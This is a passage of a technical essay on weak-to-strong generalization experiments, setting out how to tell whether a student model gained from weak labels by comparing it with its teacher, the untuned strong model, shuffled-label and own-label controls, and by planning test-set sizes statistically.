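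True labels can enter this baseline unnoticed. Wen and colleagues compared ICM with an older unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction in the model's internal states but doesn't identify which end means "true". They reported whichever end scored better, at whichever layer of the model did best, and both choices depend on the test answers. Even so, the older method lost by at least 10 points on every task. The choice of dataset can also raise the baseline's score. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that the usual test sets are balanced between true and false, have a clear answer to every question, and contain no feature that stands out more than truth does. They built datasets without these properties, and no technique they tried handled any of the challenges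 reliably. An unsupervised baseline may therefore look stronger on the usual test sets than it would on the problems that weak supervision is meant for.

### Random rewards

The most direct way to test whether the information in labels matters is to remove it, as Shao and colleagues did in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

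| Reward for each answer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the expected box | 13.8 |

The coin flips carried no information about the problems, but they produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. A weak teacher whose labels gave this model a recovery of 0.74 would have done no better than chance feedback. The wrong answers are a less pure control because Shao and colleagues needed true labels to identify them. They were also the model's most common mistakes, which Shao and colleagues note are often close to correct.

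A model can improve even when its rewards are random. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes should cancel out on average. But GRPO also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, here 20%. A token with a probability of 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. The limit therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already tended to do. When Shao and colleagues disabled the limit, random rewards no longer helped reliably, although a few runs still improved.

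Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to work through problems by writing Python code, even though it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. For this model, answers with code were right more often (60.9%) than answers without it (28.0%).

Other models lacked this habit or were bad at it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the flawed rewards, although random rewards helped the smaller ones less reliably. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Forcing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to begin with Python cut its score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

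Researchers have since disputed what the Qwen gains mean. Much of their size is due to the low starting score, since the model scored 70.8% after random rewards, only 2 points more than the untuned model with the Latin prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to data contamination, in which test problems had leaked into the model's pretraining data. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the flawed rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

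*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised answers, and traces the change to particular layers of the model. But its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen for other reasons. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find that memorisation can't fully explain the gains, because random rewards can help in uncontaminated settings too. They also find that the limit on updates makes a model's output more predictable, but that this isn't enough to improve it. In a February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

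These explanations differ on whether the training brought out a skill or a memory. Either way, the improvement came from the model and the training method, since the rewards contained no useful information.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues knew of this problem and repeated their mathematics experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because Llama models respond less to random rewards. The teacher, Gemma 3 1B, scored 43.5% and the untuned student 45.8%. Training on unfiltered labels lowered the student's score to 43.0%, while training on the same number of labels chosen by the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from true labels. The choice of labels therefore made a difference of 8 points for Llama. A third student, trained on the labels to which the teacher assigned the highest confidence, scored 44.2%, above the teacher but below the untuned model. Its PGR is therefore 0.09 and its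 recovery −0.25.

The Llama experiment supports the trust function, but it doesn't show where the Qwen3 models' gains from unfiltered labels came from. Finding that out would require a Qwen3 run with random rewards.

### Training gains and label gains

A student's improvement over the untuned model has two parts. With B and S again standing for the scores of the untuned model and the student, let N be the score of the same model after the same training with uninformative labels. Then

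S − B = (N − B) + (S − N)

N − B is the gain from training at all, and S − N is the gain from the information in the labels. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, it gained 29.1 points, 21.4 from training at all and 7.7 from the correct answers. If the untuned model is given the Latin prompt instead of the default one, the total gain falls to 9.7 points and the gain from training at all to 2.0. The gain from the correct answers is still 7.7, because it is the difference between two trained models' scores and doesn't depend on finding the right prompt for the untuned one.

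The comparison with N assumes that the uninformative labels are harmless. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own answers even when the rewards are random. But in a yes-or-no task with shuffled labels, the model trains directly on wrong answers, and the best it can do is give every question the same probability. This may push N well below B. If so, S − N includes damage from the shuffled labels that the student merely avoided.

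The strong model's own labels do not have this drawback, but they do carry information, so a comparison with them instead tests whether the teacher supplied anything that the strong model couldn't have supplied itself. Qwen3-8B did 0.8 points worse with the 1.7B teacher's labels than with its own. On chat replies, Llama 3 70B did 2.5 points worse with human labels than with its own.

On some tasks, the strong model needs labels to learn what counts as a correct answer. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked Llama 70B which of two poems was better. Unsupervised elicitation did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem. A weak teacher who knew the reader's taste could have provided labels that reflected it.

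## When is the untuned strong model the wrong comparison?

The untuned strong model may be too hard a baseline if prompting works only because the model read similar answers in pretraining. It is too easy a baseline if the model has no usable way to give an answer, or if the weak teacher already outperforms it. These objections have some merit, but they are seldom a reason to leave the untuned model out. Most call for a better baseline or a second comparison.

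### Answers the model has already seen

Today's models learn mostly from text written by people, who have written a great deal about the tasks in these experiments. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that simple science questions like those in SciQ appear in some form in the models' pretraining data, a problem they call pretraining leakage. For the tasks that will matter most, a superhuman model's training data may not contain the answers, because nobody has been able to write them. The model might instead acquire its knowledge through reinforcement learning, for example, and that knowledge could be harder to bring out.

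Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, because a prompt works especially well when it resembles something the model expects to see. They left this for later work to test. If they are right, today's experiments understate what weak labels would add on harder tasks. In an invented example, a prompt scores 75%, the student 77% and the ceiling 85%, so the student recovers 20% of the gap between the prompt and the ceiling. Without leakage, the scores might have been 60%, 72% and 82%, and the student would have recovered about 55%.

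But leakage inflates the student's score too. Burns and colleagues warn that it could make their own results overly optimistic, and those results are mostly comparisons with the teacher. Leakage is therefore a reason to doubt that either score will carry over to superhuman tasks, but it isn't a reason to prefer PGR to recovery. For the model and task at hand, comparing the student with the untuned model still shows whether the weak labels helped.

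Leakage also can't fully explain why prompting worked. All the models in the GPT-4 family had the same pretraining data, but only the largest did well when prompted. Larger models may memorize more of that data, but exposure to the answers alone was not enough to make prompting work.

Another difference between today's models and future ones makes the untuned comparison more important. A superhuman model trained on human text would probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Today's strong models have had no comparable training in imitating small models. Burns and colleagues therefore expect that copying the supervisor's errors may be a bigger problem in future than in their experiments. If it is, more students will score worse after fine-tuning than before, and only the untuned score would reveal that.

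### A model that nobody can prompt

Burns and colleagues ran a small image experiment to show that weak supervision can work without leakage. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without classification labels. A DINO model turns an image into a list of numbers, so it can't be prompted for a label.

They froze each DINO model and trained a linear classifier on top of it, using 40,000 ImageNet images labelled by AlexNet. They tested the classifier on 10,000 other images. Accuracies are in percent.

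| Student | AlexNet | Student after training | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet, so training on weak labels can draw on knowledge that a model acquired without labelled answers. This is only a proof of concept, because the weak labels trained just a linear layer and people can already recognise everyday objects.

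The untuned comparison is almost useless here. A new classifier layer guesses at random, so its accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories is about 0.1%. Measured from that baseline, recovery is 0.95 for the first student and 0.86 for the second, but a student that copied all of AlexNet's answers, including the mistakes, would have scored 0.89 and 0.76 in the same two cases. The teacher comparison is more informative because it shows how far the students went beyond copying.

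The untuned DINO models could presumably already distinguish many kinds of object, but they lacked the names, which AlexNet's labels supplied. That is a real contribution, like telling a model that a particular reader likes poems about the sun.

### A score of zero

A new classifier layer causes the same problem in language tasks, where it starts at 50% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no test. But the strong model still has its original output layer, so experimenters can simply prompt it for a 1 or a 0 and use its accuracy as the baseline.

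Uzunoğlu and colleagues scored every untuned model at 0.0% on chess puzzles, often because the model didn't write a valid move. Their prompt listed each piece and its square, and the model had to write the best move. Burns and colleagues instead used the move-by-move format of the games in their models' pretraining data, so the untuned models could simply continue the game. The two teams used different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but the 0.0% scores probably reflect the prompt at least as much as the models' chess ability.

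Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoided this problem in their world-knowledge tests. They compared the probabilities the model gave to each listed answer, so it couldn't fail by writing something unreadable. Scored this way, most of the same models did well above their teachers without fine-tuning. Scoring every legal move in the same way would give a fairer untuned baseline for chess.

One of the paper's additional experiments bears on whether the chess students learned anything beyond how to write a move. The researchers trained two students on different numbers of puzzles with true labels, with these accuracies in percent.

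| Puzzles with true labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 18.6 | 28.4 |
| 50,000 | 23.0 | 36.3 |

The students may not have learned what a move looks like from 500 examples, because they trained in batches of 128, and even 5,000 puzzles meant only about 40 updates to the weights. We can't tell from the scores how much of the jump between 5,000 and 10,000 puzzles came from learning the format and how much came from learning chess. The share of valid moves at each stage would help, as would a control group trained only on the format.

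The table does include a better baseline than zero. The teachers couldn't write moves either, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 10,000 puzzles with true labels. A developer with that many true labels could train the student on them directly, and Dong and colleagues recommend comparing against that.

| Student | 10,000 true labels | 50,000 random weak labels | 50,000 true labels | Recovery from 0.0% | Recovery from 10,000 true labels |
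|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.6 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4 | 27.0 | 36.3 | 0.74 | −0.17 |

The smaller student benefited from the weak teacher. The larger student beat its teacher, which had scored only 6.9%, by 20 points, but it did about as well or slightly better without the teacher.

### When the teacher starts ahead

If the untuned model is worse than the teacher, beating the teacher is the harder test. Recovery then has the same weakness that PGR has when the strong model starts ahead. A student that copies its teacher perfectly gets a recovery of

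R₀ = (W − B) / (C − B)

where W, B and C are again the scores of the teacher, the untuned model and the ceiling. This mirrors PGR₀, the PGR that the strong model gets for free. The rest of the algebra mirrors it too:

recovery = R₀ + (1 − R₀) × PGR

In the chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a small OLMo2 model scored 28.5%, and the larger OLMo2-7B scored 37.0% after training on a random selection of the small model's labels. The ceiling was 52.9%. Measured from an untuned score of zero, OLMo2-7B recovered 0.70 of the gap to the ceiling, but a perfect copy of its teacher would have recovered 0.54. Performance gap recovered (PGR), which is measured from the teacher's score instead, is 0.35.

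Comparing the student only with the untuned strong model is not enough when the teacher outperforms that model, because a developer would otherwise just use the teacher. The student should be compared with both, and it has to beat whichever is better.

A single score can also hide that the teacher is better than the untuned strong model in one respect and worse in another. Somerstep and colleagues designed their pirate experiment to show this. The weak teachers talked like pirates but got facts wrong, while the untuned strong model got facts right but didn't talk like a pirate. GPT-4o graded content and style separately, from 1 to 10. The table shows the grades GPT-4o-mini received on TruthfulQA questions, with Llama 2 7B as the teacher.

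| How GPT-4o-mini was trained | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| In stages, with GPT-3.5 in between | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| On the teacher's answers and its own | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| On refined answers | 7.3 | 8.0 |

The second method was a substitute for the confidence loss, which the researchers couldn't apply to OpenAI's models. For the third, they put some of the teacher's answers in a prompt, had the untuned strong model write a new answer to each question, and trained on those answers.

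The untuned model is the right baseline for content, because the question is whether training damaged abilities the model already had. Comparing styles is less fair, because the untuned model had no instruction to talk like a pirate.

### Telling the model what is wanted

The weak teachers in that experiment were explicitly told to answer as pirates. Somerstep and colleagues deliberately withheld that instruction from the strong model in both training and testing, so that it could learn the style only from the labels. That makes sense for studying how a style passes from one model to another. But GPT-3.5 could already answer accurately in pirate style when its prompt contained examples from the teacher, and a one-line instruction would probably have worked just as well.

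Some critics of weak-to-strong experiments apply the same reasoning to preference labels. If people can't follow what an AI system is doing, they will choose between two actions more or less at random, and their choices will no longer express what they want. But they still know what they want in general terms, such as a job done well and nobody hurt, and a capable model might serve them better if they simply told it that.

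This argument supports comparing against the untuned model when that model already follows instructions reliably. An instruction takes almost no effort to write and needs no labels for the task, so training on thousands of poor labels should work better than simply instructing the model. The base models Burns and colleagues used did not readily follow instructions, but anyone who works with a current assistant can run this baseline.

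The argument goes wrong when it assumes reliable instruction-following. Assistants learn to follow instructions in post-training, which relies largely on human judgement. For tasks that people judge badly, that judgement is weak supervision, so an instructed assistant isn't really a strong model free of weak supervision.

A model could also learn to follow instructions on tasks that people can check but not on tasks that they can't. Models do not always generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, the models did no better than untuned ones on the hardest puzzles. One can argue that such a failure is unlikely with instructions, because "do what the instruction says" is a simpler rule than one with an exception for very hard tasks. But this argument assumes that good behaviour extends beyond what supervisors can judge, and whether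 it does is the problem that weak-to-strong research is supposed to study.

### Theories in which the student starts from zero

Much of the theory has no untuned model worth comparing with. Wu and colleagues, for instance, start both teacher and student with all weights at zero, so the untrained student answers zero to every question. They show that the student can reach a lower error than the teacher by filtering out some of the noise in the teacher's answers.

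In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) give an example in which the teacher and student both use ridge regression, which fits a linear formula and penalises large coefficients to avoid fitting noise. They prove that a student can beat a teacher whose penalty was too small, because the student's own penalty makes up for it. If the teacher's penalty was at or above the best value, the student can never beat the teacher.

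A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the squares of the true coefficients add up to 1, and a teacher with no penalty has a squared error v, all of it random noise. Given unlimited examples to learn from, the student ends up with the teacher's coefficients multiplied by some factor c, which is below 1 and depends on the student's penalty. Its expected error is

(1 − c)² + c²v

If v is 0.5 and c is 2/3, the student's error is 0.33 and the teacher's is 0.5. The student did better just by shrinking an estimate that was too noisy, so it didn't need to know more than its teacher or be a larger model.

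This student also beats its starting point, since a student whose coefficients are all zero has an error of 1. That gain means little, because the teacher beats the starting point too. Even here, a student can beat its teacher and still do worse than its starting point. With a very noisy teacher (v = 2) and only slight shrinkage (c = 0.9), the student's error is 1.63, which is lower than its teacher's but higher than the error from answering zero every time.

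Some theories do represent pretraining, but only in the student's internal features. In another of Moniri and Hassani's models, pretraining has given the student a feature that points roughly towards the right answer. If the feature is good enough, the student can beat even a teacher with the best possible penalty. But the student's output layer still starts at zero, so before fine-tuning its answers are no better than those of a student without pretraining. An untuned score would therefore miss everything pretraining contributed, as it would for the DINO models.

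### Theories with a head start

In other theories, the student can lose what it learned in pretraining, so comparing it with its starting point is informative. Moniri and Hassani analyse a task that needs two skills, and compare it to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The conversation requires reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, as well as vocabulary and grammar, which are easier but specific to the language. Their teacher starts from random weights and learns only the easy skill, while the student already has the hard skill from pretraining.

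They prove that one step of training on the teacher's labels gives the student some of the easy skill, which it lacked before, while it keeps some of the hard one. The student improves on its starting point in that sense, but the theorem is about what its weights encode and doesn't show that its answers become more accurate. They also note that too much training could make the student forget the hard skill.

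*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* represents the student's head start from pretraining as a direction that points roughly towards the truth. Training on weak labels can then bring that direction closer to the truth. In this theory, a strong model without pretraining fails even when it learns from true labels.

The main theorem limits how far the student can be from the truth. This limit starts at the radius of a region around the truth within which training works, then falls during training towards a floor that depends on the teacher's bias and the size of the training steps. Because the limit describes the worst case, it doesn't imply that the student improves on its actual starting point. For example, if the limit starts at 0.6 and falls towards 0.2, a student that began at a distance of 0.05 could drift out to 0.2 without contradicting the theorem. The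 theorem also doesn't establish whether the floor is below the teacher's own error, though the paper defines success as beating the teacher.

The paper also tested 154 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of pretraining) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B on preference tasks, with much smaller models as teachers. Students from the earliest checkpoints couldn't beat their teachers, but later ones could. In one set of runs, the accuracy of a linear probe on the untuned checkpoint explained about 90% of the variation in how well the students did. The students learned through a new linear layer on a frozen model, so they too would have started out guessing. The probe therefore measures their head start better than their untrained answers would.

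### Two biased sources

In their 2024 theory, Somerstep and colleagues treat the pretrained strong model as a biased source of knowledge. Its answers mix several "concepts", such as different personas. The weak teacher uses the right concept but applies it badly. Fine-tuning on the teacher's labels then amounts to averaging two biased sources, and they prove that the resulting model generally can't recover the true answers.

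That result sets a limit on fine-tuning, but the student can still gain or lose, as a small example shows. Suppose the correct answer has three coefficients, (1, 0, 0), and the untuned model has (0.5, 0.5, 0), a squared error of 0.5. Fine-tuning moves the student's coefficients halfway to its teacher's.

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student | Student's error | Untuned model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
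| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.875 | 0.5 |

With the first teacher, the two sources make different mistakes that partly cancel out, and the student beats both. With the second, the student easily beats its teacher but does worse than it did before fine-tuning. Because this theory includes the untuned model's own error, it can distinguish a gain from a loss when a comparison with the teacher alone would not.

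Their experiments also included the untuned model. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 directly on solutions from any of three weak teachers did not improve it on math word problems or competition problems, and often made it substantially worse. Training on refined solutions did improve it, but GPT-4o-mini gained little even from those.

Somerstep and colleagues state the stricter test in their closing discussion, though not as a formal definition. They argue that weak-to-strong generalisation "has only truly occurred if the weakly supervised model outperforms" the strong model with no weak supervision. They add that Burns and colleagues didn't make this comparison. That is slightly too strong, because Burns and colleagues reported zero-shot scores for seven of their language tasks, although they didn't discuss how their fine-tuned students compared with those scores.

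The theory also explains how refinement can improve on the untuned strong model. The teacher's answers in the prompt only need to show the strong model which concept to use, and the strong model then supplies the content. The student's error falls towards zero as the number of examples in the prompt and the amount of training data grow. The untuned model's bias doesn't change, so the result implies that, with enough data, the student outperforms the untuned model.

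The result depends on the assumptions, however. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) study a more general version of the theory. They require a method to reach the truth, given enough data, on a task where neither the strong model nor the weak labels could do so alone. Any method that meets this standard must eventually beat both the untuned model and the teacher. They prove that plain fine-tuning and refinement both fail to meet it, because some error remains however much data there is. With refinement, the strong model usually still assigns some probability to the wrong concepts after seeing the examples in the prompt. A third method, which calculates the right mix of concepts, does meet the standard, but they describe it as an idealised procedure that may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

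## What experiment can separate beating the teacher from gaining by weak supervision?

The usual weak-to-strong experiment includes a teacher, a student and a ceiling. To tell whether the weak labels helped, experimenters must also include the untuned strong model and two control arms, and test them all on the same items. The extra training adds fairly little work. The bigger burden is getting a large enough test set, because the gain over the untuned model can be tiny compared with the lead over the teacher. In the world-knowledge experiments, fine-tuned OLMo2-13B scored 31.6 points above its teacher but only 0.9 points above the untuned model.

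### The arms

A small group could run the experiment at the scale used by Goel and colleagues, who worked with students of 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved computing power by training a small set of added weights (low-rank adapters) instead of the whole model. Yes-or-no questions would work, as long as the untuned strong model has a usable score on them. At least one teacher should be clearly less accurate than the untuned model, because a student can then have a positive PGR and still score below the untuned model.

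| Arm | Labels it trains on | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | True labels for the first half of the training questions | 1 |
| Untuned strong model | None | 0 |
| Weakly supervised student | The teacher's labels for the second half | 5 |
| Shuffled-label control | The same labels, randomly reassigned to the questions in the second half | 5 |
| Own-label control | The untuned strong model's answers to the second half | 5 |
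| Strong ceiling | True labels for the second half | 5 |

That makes 20 runs of the strong model for one task and one teacher. A second teacher adds only 10, since the own-label control and the ceiling don't depend on the teacher. Goel and colleagues did 180 runs.

Every arm of the experiment should train on yes-or-no labels, although Burns and colleagues used probabilities. A model's predictions already match its own probabilities, so the control model, which trains on its own labels, would learn nothing from them in that form.

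All versions of the strong model should also use the same prompt and output layer. Burns and colleagues initialized their two-way classifier with the weights the model already used for the tokens "0" and "1". If the prompt asks for a 0 or a 1, a student built this way starts out identical to the untuned model, so any later difference comes from training.

### Splitting the data

Goel and colleagues set aside 10,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, then divided the training examples at random between teacher and student. The same split works here, with a larger test set if the expected gain is small. Questions about the same passage should go in the same set, so that no arm trains on a near-copy of a test item.

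Someone who isn't training the models should hold the true labels for the student's half and for the test set. Training the ceiling model requires the labels for the student's half, but nobody needs the test labels until every arm has produced its final answers.

The group also needs a few separate tasks where it can freely check true labels while choosing settings. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on 8 of their 22 language datasets and only on smaller models.

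### Matching the training

The student, both controls and the ceiling should be trained on the same questions, with the same learning rate and number of updates. With 5,000 examples, batches of 32 and two passes through the data, each run takes about 310 updates. Burns and colleagues used the same batch size and number of passes.

Early stopping makes matching harder. Burns and colleagues stopped training when agreement with the weak labels was highest. The shuffled-label control can't learn to predict random labels, so this rule would stop it at an arbitrary point. The rule also favours students that copy the teacher. Training for a fixed number of updates, chosen on the separate tasks, avoids both problems.

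The student and the controls should get equal tuning effort too. If the group tries ten learning rates for the student and one for the controls, the student may score higher because of the extra search. Time spent on the untuned model's prompt also counts as tuning.

### How true labels leak in

True labels can affect the result even if no student trains on them. When Burns and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training, PGR on the language tasks was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than when they used the weak labels to decide. On reward modelling, the improvement was about 5 points. If the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points apart in accuracy, 10 percentage points of PGR equal 2 points of accuracy, more than twice OLMo2-13B's gain over its untuned version.

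Part of such an improvement can be luck, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. The same problem affects the choice of prompt. If a group tries 32 equally good prompts on 500 test items, and any two prompts differ in correctness on 10% of the items, the best-scoring prompt will look about 2 points better than it is. Choosing the stopping point on the test set inflates the student's score, and choosing the prompt there inflates the untuned model's score, so these errors can bias the comparison in either direction.

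Repeated scoring has the same effect more slowly, because each time researchers check a method against the true answers and keep the better version, they fit the method a little more closely to those items. Burns and colleagues scored their students this way many times during development. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process to limit the overfitting.

### What to fix before opening the test set

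Before anyone scores a test answer, the group should write down:

- the tasks and teachers, with a promise to report all of them (Goel and colleagues dropped three teachers entirely because training on their labels had made students worse on some tasks)
- the prompt, the number of updates and the rule for reading answers
- the number of runs, and what happens if one of them fails
- the comparisons that will decide the conclusion
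- the smallest difference that would matter, such as one point of accuracy.

The last item lets the group say that two arms are equal. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that they are equal, since the test may have been too small. Two arms count as equal if the whole 95% confidence interval for their difference lies within the chosen limits, here −1 to +1 point. Showing equality takes at least as many test items as detecting a one-point gain.

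*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence limits of this kind and a null test that compares two samples from the same model. It takes both from earlier work by Kaplan, which also included cases with a known effect. In a weak-to-strong experiment, two runs of the same arm could serve as the null test and should come out equal. The difference between the ceiling and the untuned model could serve as the known effect. If training on true labels doesn't produce a detectable gain, there is little point in looking for one from weak labels.

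### What each pattern of results would mean

The table shows how the student might compare with the other arms. "Equal" has the meaning just given, and a dash means the result doesn't affect the conclusion.

| Against teacher | Against untuned model | Against shuffled labels | Against own labels | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, with almost identical answers | – | – | – | The student copied the teacher |
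| Above | Equal | – | – | The student probably kept its own knowledge and gained nothing overall |
| – | Below | – | – | Training harmed the student |
| – | Above | Equal or below | – | The student gained from training in general |
| – | Above | Above | Equal or below | The labels' content probably helped, but the strong model could have supplied labels as good |
| Equal or below | Above | Above | Above | The student gained from the weak labels, as in ordinary teaching |
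| Above | Above | Above | Above | The student gained from the weak labels and went beyond its teacher |

More than one row can apply. For example, if the teacher is worse than the untuned model, a student that copies the teacher also counts as harm. If a result's interval is too wide to classify the result as above, below or equal, the group should report it as unresolved.

If the shuffled-label control falls well below the untuned model, the own-label control is the more informative comparison.

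Requiring the student to beat both the teacher and the untuned model doesn't call for a stricter significance threshold, because one lucky result isn't enough to pass. A stricter threshold is needed if success in any one of several comparisons would count as overall success. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the analysis from two models to any number. In a test of six models on 1,497 questions, claims about their ranking held up only when the analysis accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

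### Sorting the test items

A student with the same total score as the untuned model may have lost 80 correct answers and gained 80 others. Experimenters can detect such changes by sorting the test items by whether the teacher and the untuned model were right, then counting the answers that the student corrected or lost in each group.

Here is an invented test of 1,000 yes-or-no items. The teacher gets 600 right, the untuned model 750 and the student 720.

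| Teacher | Untuned model | Items | Student right | Corrected | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 500 | 490 | – | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | 50 | 50 | – |
| Wrong | Right | 250 | 165 | – | 85 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 15 | 15 | – |
| All items | | 1,000 | 720 | 65 | 95 |

The student beat its teacher by 12 points but ended 3 points below the untuned model. It got 95 items wrong that the untuned model had answered correctly, and got only 65 right that the untuned model had missed. The teacher was also wrong on 85 of those 95 items. Since the items are yes-or-no, the student must have switched to the teacher's wrong answer on all 85.

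Where the two models disagreed, the student was more likely to end up with the teacher's answer when the teacher was right (50%) than when it was wrong (34%). It still lost accuracy on these items because the teacher was wrong on 250 of them and right on only 100. To break even, the student would have had to adopt the teacher's correct answers at two and a half times the rate of its wrong ones.

Some changes would have happened with any training. Goel and colleagues found that about 10% of a model's predictions flipped when they trained it on a different random half of the data, even with true labels. The counts in a single row are also one-sided by construction, since the student can only lose correct answers on items that the untuned model got right. Experimenters should therefore make the same table for the shuffled-label and own-label controls and compare each row with the student's.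 If the own-label control also lost 80 answers in the third row, the teacher's labels would be a poor explanation for the student's 85 losses.

### How many test items are enough

The same counts determine how large the test set must be. Give each item +1 if the student is right and the other model wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. The average of these numbers is the accuracy difference, δ. The average of their squares is d, the share of items on which the two models differ in correctness. The variance is therefore d − δ², and the standard error of the difference is

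√((d − δ²) / n)

for n independent items. In the invented example, d is 160/1,000 = 0.16 and δ is −0.03. The standard error is 1.26 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −5.5 to −0.5 points. If the analysts treated the two scores as if they came from separate tests, the interval would run from −6.9 to +0.9, and they could no longer be confident that training did harm. This is why every arm should answer the same items.

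Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such comparisons. For right-or-wrong scores with one answer per item, it becomes

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

If a student and its untuned version differ in correctness on 10% of items, detecting a gain of 0.9 points, like that of OLMo2-13B, takes about 9,700 items. If the student and its teacher differ in correctness on 40% of items, detecting a 30-point lead over the teacher takes only a few dozen (the formula gives about 27, but it is rough for such small numbers). A test set large enough for the teacher comparison can therefore be hundreds of times too small for the untuned comparison.

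| Accuracy difference | Items needed if d = 0.05 | Items needed if d = 0.10 | Items needed if d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |

According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for these comparisons, a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise. With the 5,000 test items of Goel and colleagues, a gain of about 1.3 points would be reliably detectable if d is 0.10. With the 500 problems of MATH-500, the gain would have to be about 5.6 points if d is 0.20. Pooling several tasks makes smaller gains detectable, but the result then describes the average task, and gains on some tasks can hide a loss on another.

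The formula assumes that the items are independent, but two yes-or-no items made from the same multiple-choice question, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer, are not. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage. If the standard error of a difference between two models also tripled, the test would need about nine times as many items. The remedy is to calculate the standard error from whole passages or original questions, and to count those rather than individual items when planning the test.

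When the strong model writes out its reasoning, its answer to the same question can vary between attempts. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise. In one of Miller's calculations, sampling ten answers instead of one for each of 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. For yes-or-no items, experimenters can avoid the noise by reading the model's probabilities directly.

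### Why several runs

Repeating the training shows how much the result depends on chance events such as the order of the examples. But the spread between runs doesn't capture all the uncertainty, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Every run is tested on the same questions, so the spread leaves out the variation that comes from which questions are in the test.

A large test set can't replace repeated runs either. Wang compared models that differed only in their random training seed. On one benchmark, more of these pairs differed significantly than chance would predict, while on HellaSwag, fewer did. With one run per arm, a significant gap between the student and a control might therefore come from the seeds rather than the labels.

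The group can average each question's score over the five runs before comparing arms, and calculate the confidence interval by resampling both questions and runs. Five runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between training runs, so the report should also list each run's gain.

### Why the test needs true labels

Unlabelled data can show how often two models agree, but in general they can't show whether training helped. Li and Cai prove this with two hypothetical worlds that can't be told apart without true labels.

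Each input has three independent features, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v. The student can't represent v, so it learns 2u + z from the teacher's predictions. In one world the true answer is ½u + v, and in the other it is −½u − v. The average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients in the difference between the prediction and the true answer.

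| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 |
| Student's error | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 |
| Student's gain over teacher | −1 | +3 |

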